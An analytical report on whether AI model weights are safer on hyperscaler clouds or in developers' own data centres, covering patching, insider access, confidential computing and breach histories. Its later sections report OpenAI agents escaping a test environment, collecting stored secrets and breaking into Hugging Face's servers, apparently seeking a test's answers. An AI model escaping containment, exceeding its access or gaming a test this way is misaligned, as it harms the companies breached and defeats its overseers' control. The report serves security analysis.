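Patching has become more urgent because AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can repair them. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in important software. The launch partners included AWS, Google and Microsoft (Anthropic, 2026), so all three hosts could search their own systems before the model was on general sale. AWS was testing the model in its security operations, where it was "already helping us strengthen our code", according to a statement McCann quotes in *Glasswing*.

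By late May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as serious, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. It had reported about 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. The count of repairs was early, since maintainers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic thought it had missed some. Business customers using a different Anthropic tool had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster largely because they were fixing their own code.

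Hyperscalers have an advantage in finding and fixing flaws because they write much of the software on their servers, own the servers, and can install a repair everywhere without asking anyone. Microsoft says it now automatically patches about three million flaws a month in its containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. It has also built an AI system that examines a cloud service's code, permissions, network and live state together to find weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. Microsoft's engineers confirmed more than 90% of the system's findings.

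A developer with its own data centre would have to keep up with the same security fixes with fewer people. RAND's 2024 SL3 standard allows seven days to install critical security updates on production systems. In Microsoft's latest data, the median time from the discovery of a flaw in real use to a working attack is well under 24 hours. The two periods don't start at exactly the same moment, but a developer that took the full seven days would probably leave a critical flaw open for most of a week after attackers had learned to use it.

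Large providers' advantage in patching software has two limits. First, the developer often supplies the software closest to the weights. A developer that manages its own service brings its own inference code and machine-learning libraries, and Amazon will not patch those for Anthropic if Anthropic runs the service. RAND warned that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. Second, large providers use open-source software too. They can write their own fixes when volunteers are slow, but they still have to test each change before rolling it out across a very complicated system.

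Early access to Mythos Preview didn't put the hosts ahead of Anthropic, which built the model, or OpenAI, which uses its own most advanced systems in its defence. It gave Amazon an edge over a smaller developer whose models are worse at security work. Thieves presumably want Anthropic's and OpenAI's weights most, and the hosts' only advantage over those two companies is that they own the platform on which the repairs have to be made.

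Attackers have the same kind of tools. Microsoft believes that attackers are getting the benefits of AI first, and Infosecurity Magazine's article *Microsoft* reports that, once inside a network, they can now steal credentials and data in minutes instead of days. The share of incidents that began with an attack on an internet-facing program rose from 15% in 2025 to 24% in 2026, probably in part because of AI. In October and November, Amazon's decoys recorded requests from AI agents that criminals were running on ARTEX, an open-source tool for automated penetration testing. The most sophisticated intrusions still need a lot of work from the best human operators, according to Adnkronos.

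AI could therefore raise the risk of theft everywhere and still make the cloud the better choice. Quick central patching now matters more against criminals who exploit published flaws, and a small security team falls behind sooner. Patching helps less against states. RAND expects capable attackers to hold several unreported flaws at a time, and these can't be patched until a defender finds them. A host that searches its own code with a strong model should find and fix some of them, though we don't know how many because states don't disclose the flaws they hold.

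Better patching doesn't fix excessive permissions. When Microsoft's own testers attack systems, they mostly succeed because of what the company calls "too much standing access, too loosely enforced", meaning that too many accounts keep powerful permissions all the time. Moving to a hyperscaler won't fix this for developers, who can do it without one.

### Whether a developer could catch up in time

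RAND's advice for young companies is close to the providers' own argument. It suggests that small and medium-sized organisations are probably better off relying on large, trusted platforms. At the lower security levels, it expects home-made systems to introduce more flaws than they fix. But from security level 3 (SL3) upwards, RAND thinks developers should invest in more tailored protection built on top of established infrastructure.

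Theft is irreversible, so weights need protection from the first day they are in a data centre. A developer that opened its own would have to put the weights there while its guards and procedures were still new. RAND warned that some higher-level measures may take years to put in place. One of its SL4 measures is matching the controls behind FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest ordinary security rating for cloud services. All three hyperscalers have already earned that rating for at least parts of their clouds.

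Money is a much smaller obstacle for AI developers than it was. Microsoft's 2021 security pledge works out at $4 billion a year, less than a tenth of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2026. Most of that revenue goes on computing, but no developer would need to spend as much as Microsoft, because it has far less to defend. A few hundred skilled staff could plausibly protect one company's accounts, code and weights. It would take far more people to run guarded data centres in many countries, design server chips, or monitor attacks on millions of other customers. Developers are mainly at a disadvantage in these areas, and more revenue won't change that within a year or two.

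RAND has doubts about standard cloud services at SL4 because that level requires the developer's machines to have at least a room of their own. Physical limits on the connections should also cap how much data can leave each year at something like 5% of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, the cap would be 50 gigabytes, which a busy public service would soon use up. Neither Anthropic nor Amazon could run Claude for all its customers that way today. Amazon could probably build such a site for a few sensitive uses sooner than Anthropic could, since it already designs the chips and operates separate data centres for classified American government work.

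## How many people at a cloud provider could reach the weights

A large cloud provider's security staff guard the weights against outsiders, but it also employs technicians, engineers and managers who work close to the machines. In a public argument about Claude's hosts in 2025, estimates of the number of people with relevant access ranged from 50 to 3,000, mainly because the two sides were counting different things.

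Authorised access is permission to handle the weights, which the developer grants to people whose work requires it. Potential access is the practical ability to get a usable copy by abusing one's position. Someone can have either without the other. A researcher with permission to test a model may have to use a tool that prevents her from copying the weights. A repair technician may have no permission to handle the weights but still work on an opened server while it is running.

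Theft risk depends on how many people could reach the weights, which is harder to count than how many have permission. A company can look up permissions in its own records, but it can only estimate how many people could get around its controls.

### RAND's experts and the low tens

RAND's SL3 limits apply to authorised access. They allow up to 20 people to copy the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own code on them through a system that restricts how much data comes out.

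Some of the experts behind the study told RAND that the weights can't be secure unless the developer drastically cuts the number of people with authorised access, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Every extra person is someone a spy could bribe or whose account a hacker could steal, but small groups slow down research. Thiergart (2025), co-leader of a task force on reaching SL5, argued in the talk *Security* that the strict separation of information in most US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

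RAND thought that better tools could ease this conflict. In one of its examples, each approved researcher can take out 1 gigabyte of results a month, so one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model. RAND advises assuming that a tenth of the file, or less, might be enough for a thief, which cuts the time to about eight years. It would take fifty researchers colluding to do it in two months. With a tool like this, the number of authorised people matters much less than if each of them could open the file.

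### Habryka's count and Karnofsky's

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. Much of the debate was about whether Anthropic had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but Habryka's argument started from the claim that an AI company's weights are at most as secure as its compute providers.

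He pointed out that Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds and had just become available on Microsoft's. He inferred that its weights were in a large number of ordinary data centres, where he thought Anthropic probably had no cameras and no access logs that the host couldn't alter. He concluded that if a senior executive at a host wanted the weights, a team could get to the machines and extract them "without too much difficulty".

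The number of regions where a model is sold is an imperfect guide to the number of data centres that hold its weights, because a provider can sell a model in one region and answer the requests from another. But Claude has so many customers that its weights must be in many data centres, so this weakens the argument only slightly.

Jason Clinton, by then Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied the same protections in clouds as everywhere else, but that he couldn't discuss specific partners. Holden Karnofsky, also at Anthropic, replied that he doubted the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also thought executives were unlikely to approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable. Both had helped with RAND's study, Clinton as one of its experts and Karnofsky by assisting with editing and review.

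They also disagreed about how many people could reach the weights. Anthropic's policy excluded the risk from "sophisticated insiders", people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka estimated that this group numbered 2,000 to 3,000 if it included the hosts' staff, but didn't explain how he got that figure. He and the people he had asked had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky replied that he didn't think thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorised access, and that Anthropic's own staff probably outnumbered the outsiders who did.

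Both estimates could be right, because Habryka was estimating potential access and Karnofsky was estimating authorised access. Habryka replied that almost nobody at a host would have authorised access to the weights, but that this didn't matter because a thief doesn't ask for permission. Karnofsky separately guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but didn't have permission to use the weights would find it quite difficult to take them, though he said he wasn't personally confident of that. Habryka later put the number of people with both opportunity and motive in the hundreds, or perhaps only the tens.

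The debate depends on what each kind of employee could do, so a head count alone is of little use. In an invented example, 3,000 people can enter the data halls and 75 engineers can change the software that handles the weights. One person in 10,000 tries to steal the weights in a given year, and attempts succeed 1% of the time in the first group and half the time in the second. The larger group then adds 0.3 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, and the smaller group adds nearly 0.4.

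### A data-hall technician

Technicians who replace failed parts and cables can physically reach the servers, though they have no permission to handle the weights and usually no account on the servers' software.

AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes the company's controls on physical access to its data centres. Staff have to pass two-factor authentication at least twice to reach a data-centre floor. AWS gives access only to employees and contractors with a business need, withdraws it when that need ends, and logs and audits employees' entries. It keeps used storage devices under its control until staff have securely wiped them. These are AWS's own claims, but they describe ordinary good practice and there is little reason to doubt them in outline.

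A commenter defending the hosts under Habryka's post argued that being close to a server is different from having access to its data, which is true for a technician acting alone. Stealing a server is unlikely to yield the weights, so he would have to tamper with a running machine without a colleague or camera noticing, using equipment and skills that his job doesn't require. He also probably wouldn't know which servers held Claude.

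Habryka's reply assumed unlimited access to a typical rack while it was processing the weights. He said he would then need only a mildly sophisticated security team to get them out unencrypted. Physical access is much more dangerous when a team has plenty of time and no supervision. A lone technician has neither advantage. But a foreign intelligence service could supply the equipment and training, and the technician would only have to let its people in or install something for them. That may be why RAND's SL4 standard, the first meant to stop states, does not let one or two people reach the machines without further approval.

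### An engineer with production access

In many companies, a few administrators can log in to every production server (one that serves real customers) and read whatever is in its memory, including the weights if the server is running a model. Administrators at cloud providers would be the most dangerous insiders there if their accounts gave them the same access.

AWS says that none of its operators can log in to the servers that host customers' virtual machines or read those machines' memory. It says operators doing maintenance can send only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The commenter relied mainly on this design, called the Nitro System, and on a review of it by the security firm NCC Group.

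Redford and Kuan (2023) interviewed several senior Nitro engineers and read Amazon's internal documents for *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*. They concluded that the design fully supported seven claims AWS had made about it. Operators' permissions expire quickly, and quotas limit how many machines each operator can affect. The design also has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. Such procedures are often the weak point in similar systems. The reviewers thought a malicious employee could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

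Their review is good evidence about the design, but it doesn't prove as much as the commenter suggested. AWS commissioned it, and the reviewers did no hands-on testing. They left out the Nitro cards, the hypervisor (the program that divides a server among several virtual machines) and all physical security. They said they couldn't confirm that Amazon had built the system its engineers described. They finished in April 2023, so they reviewed an earlier version of the system than the one that runs Claude today. AWS (2026) has since said that its AI chips also allow no operator access, and has written the restrictions into its service terms. Those terms give a developer grounds to sue, but a lawsuit can't undo a theft.

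Nitro's protections for the host servers only keep the staff who maintain those servers away from whatever a customer runs on them. If Amazon manages the model service itself, another group of its engineers writes and updates the inference software, which has to read the weights. Whether one of these engineers could steal a copy depends on how many colleagues must approve a change to that software, and on whether the software can output anything except answers.

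The commenter used Amazon to stand for any competently run provider. But neither the design documents nor the review covers Google or Microsoft, so the argument is much weaker for them. Habryka thought Microsoft's data centres were substantially less secure than Amazon's or Google's, though he stressed that he wasn't confident.

Even so, the evidence suggests that Amazon does not have thousands of engineers who could copy Claude's weights from their desks. A young company that built its own data centre would have to create similar restrictions, and until it did, its administrators might well be able to log in to the servers holding the weights.

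### The Google engineer who took trade secrets

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, shows that an employee can misuse authorised access. US prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets in March 2024 and later added charges of economic espionage. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

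Ding had uploaded confidential files to a personal account over about a year while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Thiergart put the number at more than 500. The files described the chips in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. Google discovered the main uploads only months after they ended.

The Ding case is good evidence that a trusted engineer at a hyperscaler may want to steal AI technology, and that an employer known for its security may be slow to notice. It is weaker evidence that an engineer could copy the weights, which Ding wasn't convicted of taking. Many employees' jobs require reading documents like those he took, but few require opening a weights file. Copying out a weights file would also be much easier to spot if the host monitored large transfers.

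Screening would be of limited help. RAND recommends background checks for all employees at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights. It also cites a US Defense Department report which found that, in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. So most cases had no such warning, and in the rest a colleague still had to report it.

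### A contractor

A contractor may do the same work as an employee, but a different company hires them, so the host relies on that company's vetting. AWS allows some contractors into its data centres and has its own staff escort visitors. An escort provides little protection without understanding what the visitor is doing.

In July 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain its cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The engineers had no direct access, so they passed instructions to "digital escorts", people in the United States with security clearances, who entered the commands. Many escorts knew much less about the technology than the engineers they supervised, so they couldn't reliably tell whether a command was harmful.

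Microsoft initially said the arrangement followed government rules. A few days after the report, it said engineering teams in China would no longer provide technical assistance for the Defense Department's cloud. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review of the department's cloud services. ProPublica didn't report that anybody had stolen data this way, and the systems weren't used to host AI. But the case shows that a list of people with authorised access can leave out many of the people with potential access. Such a list would have included the escorts but not the engineers in China, who decided what the commands did.

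The problem also arose in a cloud reserved for sensitive government work, the kind of separate environment RAND recommends for weights at SL3. Separate machines protect the weights from other customers, but they don't determine who maintains those machines.

### An executive who can give orders

A senior executive probably has no account on the servers and couldn't personally extract the weights. Habryka worried that an executive could order others to do it and arrange a cover story that would make the logs and guards less useful.

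Technical restrictions like Nitro's make this harder by increasing the number of people who have to take part. If stealing the weights requires five people, and each independently has a 10% chance of going along with it, the chance that all five agree is one in 100,000. The true chance would be much higher, because an executive could choose people who were likely to comply or tell them that the work was routine maintenance. It should still be far lower than if one administrator could do everything. RAND's SL4 measures include telling staff whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official seems to be involved.

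Habryka also thought it was about 50% likely that at least one of the three hosts had a corporate espionage team capable of such a theft, and about 6% likely that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. An even split of that 6% among the three companies would be about 2% each. The risk of an actual theft would be lower, since an attempt could fail.

Habryka used a hypothetical to show how stealing weights might become worthwhile for Microsoft. He supposed that having the best AI model accounted for 30% of Microsoft's share price, and that stealing Claude would make the company 10 percentage points more likely to have the best model, with a less than 10% chance of being caught. The expected gain would be 3% of the company's value. At a 10% chance of being caught, the theft would pay in expectation only if getting caught cost the company less than 30% of its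 value. A critic replied that theft would probably be a felony, could send executives to prison and would permanently damage the company. Habryka compared the situation to Volkswagen's, which cheated on emissions tests despite huge potential penalties.

The 6% figure still looks too high, though the Volkswagen case is a good reason not to call such a theft impossible. A host that stole Claude would risk its investment in Anthropic and its share of the $269 billion that Anthropic has promised the three companies. To get much benefit from the theft, the host would also have to let many engineers work with the stolen model, and any of them could expose it. The motive could grow if models become much more valuable, as Karnofsky acknowledged.

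Of Habryka's claims, the one about physical access is therefore the strongest and the one about motive the weakest. NCC Group's review, the only independent evidence in the debate, excluded physical attacks. A host that controls the building, the guards and the records can give a team the time and privacy that a technician lacks. Foreign intelligence services might try to recruit an executive for the same reason, whatever the company's own interests.

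His starting claim, that weights are at most as secure as the host, also holds if the host's staff control the machines that decrypt the weights.

### What confidential computing changes

Confidential computing is meant to keep the host's staff from reaching the weights. The chip encrypts whatever it writes to memory, using a key that never leaves the hardware. When the machine starts, the chip computes and signs a digital fingerprint of the software it is running. If the developer's key server finds that the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches a version the developer has approved, it sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the protected hardware loads them.

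If an executive at the host ordered staff to install altered software, the software's fingerprint would no longer match and the developer's server would not send the key. The thief would then need help from someone at the developer or a flaw in the approved software. This check greatly reduces the number of people at the host who could reach the weights, and it is the strongest reason to doubt that a host's security always limits the developer's.

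For SL4, RAND requires the key that encrypts the weights to be created inside the protected hardware and stay there. The hardware must also run only audited software that returns the model's answers and nothing else. If an approved program could export the weights, encrypting the memory wouldn't stop someone from using it to steal them.

It isn't publicly known how much Claude's hosts use protected hardware. One participant in the debate assumed that the weights already ran inside such hardware, which received keys only when needed. Habryka inferred that they didn't from a paper in which Anthropic described what secure inference would require, because most of its recommendations weren't standard practice in data centres. The paper is only modest evidence for his view, because a company can publish recommendations that it already follows.

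Confidential computing's main limit is physical access. In 2025, researchers who had physical access to a machine defeated the hardware this technology relies on. It therefore does much more to stop engineers and executives who work through software than to stop a team that can open the server. A host using it would still need guards, cameras and rules against anyone being alone with the machines, and the developer would still have to trust the host to maintain these protections.

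A developer also has to trust whoever makes the hardware. Users of Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's isolated environment, must assume that Amazon's hypervisor behaves correctly, according to Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024). Anthropic runs Claude partly on chips designed by Amazon and Google, so the host may also have designed the hardware meant to keep its own staff out. Chips from an independent company such as Nvidia would separate the two roles, but Anthropic would then have to trust Nvidia's engineers as well.

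## What the breach records of cloud providers and AI developers show

Critics of cloud hosting point out that foreign spies got into Microsoft twice in 2023, and its defenders point to breaches at AI developers. A breach matters for model weights only if the same failure could have given the intruder a readable copy, and in many famous breaches it could not have. That depends on whether control failed in the provider's central systems, on its office network, in a customer's account or at the developer.

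A failure is most serious in the control plane, the provider's own systems for managing identities, keys and machines. The control plane has authority over every customer's environment, so customers can do little to protect themselves if it fails.

### The stolen Microsoft key

In May 2023, Chinese hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began breaking into Microsoft's hosted email. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a US panel of government officials and industry experts, interviewed 20 organisations and had Microsoft's full cooperation.

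When someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the email service checks. The system signs each token with a secret key so the service can tell it is genuine. Storm-0558 had obtained one of these keys and used it to sign its own tokens.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, and it had no alert for old keys. A separate flaw let tokens signed with the consumer key open business and government email accounts. The key and the flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any account in Microsoft's hosted email service.

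The Board found the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture "inadequate", partly because other large providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google rebuilt its identity system after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009, and has since linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that attack. It records most of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject one it never issued. Amazon gives each customer's users their own keys, and a signed request authorises only one specific action. The Board's review is therefore much stronger evidence against Microsoft than against cloud hosting in general.

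The Board found that the stolen key could have opened other Microsoft applications, and some made by outside companies, but did not suggest that it could open the storage or virtual machines where an AI developer would keep weights. The danger to weights was therefore mostly indirect. If a developer used Microsoft's email, the hackers could have read its engineers' messages, which might contain passwords, descriptions of internal systems and the names of people who handle the weights.

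Microsoft had investigated 46 hypotheses but still didn't know how the hackers had got the key when the Board finished its review. In September 2023 it said publicly that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory. It soon realised that it had found no dump containing the key, but it corrected the statement only in March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because Microsoft couldn't be sure it had shut the hackers out if it didn't know how they had got in.

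Someone stole a signing key, one of a hyperscaler's most important secrets, and the company couldn't explain how. That should worry anyone who keeps weights on its cloud, but a signing key is tiny compared with a model's weights, so a model would probably be harder to steal.

The case is also old. Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, wrote that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security. Because Joyce sat on the Board, his praise is more credible than the company's own. But the next serious flaw in Microsoft's control plane became known more than a year later.

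### A flaw that put Azure customers within reach

Entra ID is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Each customer organisation has its own separate section, called a tenant. In July 2025 the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that he could pose as any user, including the most powerful administrators, in almost any tenant. His paper *One Token to rule them all* attributes this to a kind of token that Microsoft's services used among themselves, combined with an old interface that failed to check which customer a token came from. No security setting in the customer's own tenant would have stopped an attacker.

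This flaw came much closer to exposing the weights than the stolen key did. A thief who knew of it could have taken over a developer's tenant and then reached any Azure storage the developer controlled, because a tenant's top administrators can give themselves rights over everything the organisation runs in Azure. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the main public catalogue of software weaknesses, rates its severity at 10, the highest possible score.

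The thief might still not have got readable weights. If the developer kept the decryption key outside Azure and released it only to approved software, an administrator's account would not have been enough to decrypt them. An alarm on large transfers might also have sounded, unless the thief used the same account to disable it. Changing settings would normally have left log entries, but they would have looked like a genuine administrator's work.

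Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July, and Microsoft had fixed it worldwide by 17 July. SecurityWeek noted that customers didn't have to do anything. This is a best-case example of the providers' advantage in patching. If the flaw had been in software that thousands of companies ran themselves, many would have been exposed for weeks.

Microsoft found no sign in its own records that anyone had abused the flaw. This is only moderately reassuring, because the finding is hard to check. Mollema said that issuing the tokens left no log and that the old interface didn't log the requests it received, though Microsoft may have records that outsiders can't see.

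Microsoft's national clouds, which it runs separately for certain governments, were probably safer. They sign tokens with their own keys, so Mollema thought it unlikely that an attacker could have crossed into them from the public cloud, though he had no access to one and couldn't test this. If he was right, the case is a good argument for RAND's advice to keep weights on a separate network at SL3 and above.

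### Russian spies in Microsoft's email

The second group of spies entered Microsoft in November 2023. Microsoft calls them Midnight Blizzard, and the US government attributes their operations to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft said they had guessed the password of an old test account that had no second login step, then used the account's permissions to read the email of senior executives and security and legal staff. Nearly two months after disclosing the break-in, Microsoft added that they had also reached some of its source code and internal systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board didn't investigate this intrusion, but was troubled that it came months after the Chinese one.

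Microsoft said it had no evidence that the spies had compromised the systems it hosts for customers. The office network, where employees write email, is meant to be separate from the machines that do customers' work, so the spies would have needed several more steps to reach the weights. Source code would have helped, because they could have searched it for flaws. Some of the stolen emails contained passwords and other secrets that customers had sent to Microsoft, and the spies tried to use them.

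A developer that rents from Microsoft may therefore lose secrets through Microsoft's email as well as its own. The developer can avoid this risk by never sending credentials to support staff. Leaving the cloud would also remove it, but the same intelligence service could still attack the developer's own office network.

### When the customer's side fails

Many breaches of data in the cloud involve no failure by the provider. In 2019 Paige Thompson, who had left her engineering job at Amazon about three years earlier, copied personal data on about 100 million Americans and six million Canadians from storage that the bank Capital One rented from AWS. Prosecutors said that she scanned the cloud for customers with badly configured accounts. At Capital One, she used a misconfigured firewall to get credentials that let her read the bank's storage and decrypt the data. A jury convicted her in 2022.

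The mistake behind the Capital One breach could also expose a developer's weights. If a developer gives an internet-facing program permission to read and decrypt the stored weights, anyone who takes over the program gets the same permission. Amazon said its underlying infrastructure hadn't failed. Capital One said this kind of weakness wasn't specific to the cloud, which is true, since an administrator can also misconfigure a firewall in a company's own data center.

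The Snowflake thefts of 2024 were simpler. Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data on machines it rents from the hyperscalers. Criminals used stolen passwords, some several years old, to log in to accounts whose owners hadn't turned on a second login step. They took records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, helped notify about 165 organisations that might have lost data. It traced every case it handled to customers' stolen credentials and found no evidence of a breach of Snowflake's own systems.

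Snowflake was partly to blame because it had let customers use its service without a second login step. The shared responsibility model makes it easy to forget that a provider's default settings matter. Frontier developers are unlikely to protect their weights with a password alone. They are more likely to overlook an unused account, as Microsoft did with its test account.

The customer's mistakes can also do more damage in a cloud than at a private site. By default, someone with valid credentials can often read cloud storage from anywhere. If the storage is on a private network with no internet connection, a thief with stolen credentials also has to get into the network. A developer can set up similar limits in the cloud, and all three hyperscalers sell the tools, but the developer's staff have to use them correctly every time they create storage.

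### Attacks that spared the hosted version

In July 2025 attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. They hit organisations that ran SharePoint on their own servers, while the version that Microsoft hosts was unaffected. Microsoft identified two Chinese state groups among the attackers. It had patched related flaws earlier that month, but the patches were incomplete, so it had to issue new ones during the attacks. The victims included the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The department said that the damage was minimal, partly because it mostly used Microsoft's cloud.

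Hosting had protected customers in the same way in 2021, when hackers attacked the self-run version of Microsoft's email software. SharePoint servers hold documents, so the attackers wouldn't have found weights on them. But an attacker who controls one server inside a company's network can more easily reach others. A developer that left the cloud would run more software of this kind itself.

According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, some of OpenAI's models got out of a closed test environment in July 2026 through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. No patch existed at the time, so even a quick security team couldn't have installed one. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which has fixed it.

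These cases suggest that the cloud is safer against flaws in widely used software, but they all involve ordinary office programs. They are weaker evidence about inference software, which the developer often supplies itself.

### The AI developers' own record

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and taken details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because no customer information was involved and it believed the hacker was a private individual. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep out foreign spies.

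In both this breach and the Russian intrusion into Microsoft, the thief got internal discussions from the company's office systems. The forum's contents could have helped a thief plan an attack on the weights, though we don't know how much technical detail they included.

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal files twice in March 2026. A wrong setting in its publishing system left nearly 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone, including a draft announcement of Mythos. Days later, a release of its programming tool, Claude Code, accidentally included the tool's source code, about half a million lines. Anthropic attributed both mistakes to human error. Neither exposed model weights, which no company would put in its publishing system. The mistakes are better evidence of how carefully Anthropic handled its other files in a hurried month than of how well it protects its weights.

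The contractors who misused an API key for Mythos Preview in April didn't get any weights either. They worked for Anthropic's suppliers, and a developer faces this kind of risk whether or not it rents machines from a cloud.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) provides better evidence of the company's weaknesses than these incidents do. It describes a company-wide security drive that started in early April, after the security team had concluded that "our exposure was growing faster than our defenses". Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new features, and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

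The second measure, blocking outgoing traffic by default, is one of the most useful against weight theft, since a thief who has opened the file still has to send it somewhere. Its adoption means that at least some clusters lacked this protection before spring 2026, by which time Anthropic's weights had been worth stealing for years. Most teams had met the drive's goals by early summer. Too much standing access was also the weakness that Microsoft's own testers exploited most, so a very large company and a young one share the problem.

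OpenAI's own models caused its worst incident. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reported that the models, running as agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps), got into OpenAI's systems and gained access to hundreds of stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. This doesn't show that they could have reached the weights, because a company may keep the keys to its weights separately. But the agents started inside a test environment meant to contain them, and a human intruder who got into that environment might have reached the same secrets.

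### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents' main target was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for many organisations. Most of its models are free for anyone to download, but it also stores private ones. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected credentials for its cloud and its clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The agents behind the intrusion eventually ran code on 41 of its production servers, according to International Business Times. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the only customer content they got into was five datasets, whose names suggested a link to the test they were trying to pass. They touched no customer-facing models.

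A similar attack could probably have exposed private weights, because the agents had a foothold on production servers and stolen credentials. They seem to have left the models alone mainly because they were looking for the answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the cloud was a trial run that simulated the action without carrying it out. In the 2023 email theft, the stolen key would have opened almost any mailbox, but Microsoft believed that the hackers had limited themselves to a few hundred to avoid detection. The number of victims in both cases is therefore a poor guide to how many there could have been.

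Hugging Face is far smaller than Amazon, so the attack is better evidence about small hosts than about hyperscalers. Hugging Face noticed the intruder itself, using AI to sort through its security alerts. The attacking agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed, but a thief who can try that many things with little effort will find small mistakes that a human team might miss.

The agents also passed through Modal Labs, a company that rents out computing power. Hugging Face first implied that the agents had hacked Modal, then corrected itself. One of Modal's customers had left a program open to the public internet, and the agents used it as a base. The mistake was the customer's, as at Capital One, and Modal's own infrastructure stayed intact.

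### Why counting incidents misleads

Microsoft has more serious incidents in this record than any AI developer. But the number of known incidents depends on how many people attack a company, how many break-ins it notices and how many it makes public, so the comparison does not by itself show that weights are safer with the developer.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider faces 1,000 serious attempts a year and 0.5% succeed. The provider discovers and publishes four of the five break-ins. A developer faces 40 attempts, of which 5% succeed, and it publishes one of the two break-ins. The public record then shows four break-ins at the provider and one at the developer, so the provider looks much worse, even though an attempt against the developer is ten times as likely to succeed.

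A developer that moves its weights to Microsoft cares how often an intruder there could reach the developer's files, which the success rate doesn't measure either. Most of the provider's five break-ins might involve only the office network or one customer. But if one break-in gives the intruder control over all customers' files, the developer is exposed to an attack that may have been aimed at somebody else, such as a government department. Such an attack wouldn't affect a developer that ran its own site.

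The few cases with known dates don't clearly support the common assumption that cloud providers notice more of their break-ins because they collect so much data.

| Incident | Who noticed first | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Capital One data theft, 2019 | An outsider, who emailed the bank | About four months |
| Theft of email with Microsoft's key, 2023 | US State Department | About a month |
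| Russian intrusion into Microsoft, 2023–24 | Microsoft | About six weeks |
| Misuse of Mythos Preview, 2026 | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | About two weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 | Hugging Face | Less than a week |
| Escape of OpenAI's agents, 2026 | OpenAI, after Hugging Face went public | About nine days |

The table includes only break-ins that somebody noticed, so the true average delay in detection must be longer. Microsoft took longer to detect the Russian spies than Hugging Face took to detect OpenAI's agents, despite having a much larger security operation. The comparison isn't quite fair to Microsoft, because spies trying to stay hidden are harder to find than agents that try thousands of things in a few days.

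The State Department caught the 2023 theft because it had paid Microsoft extra for a detailed log of mailbox access and had written its own alert for unusual entries. Most other victims hadn't bought that log, so Microsoft didn't have those records to give them. The Cyber Safety Review Board said providers should include such logs at no extra charge.

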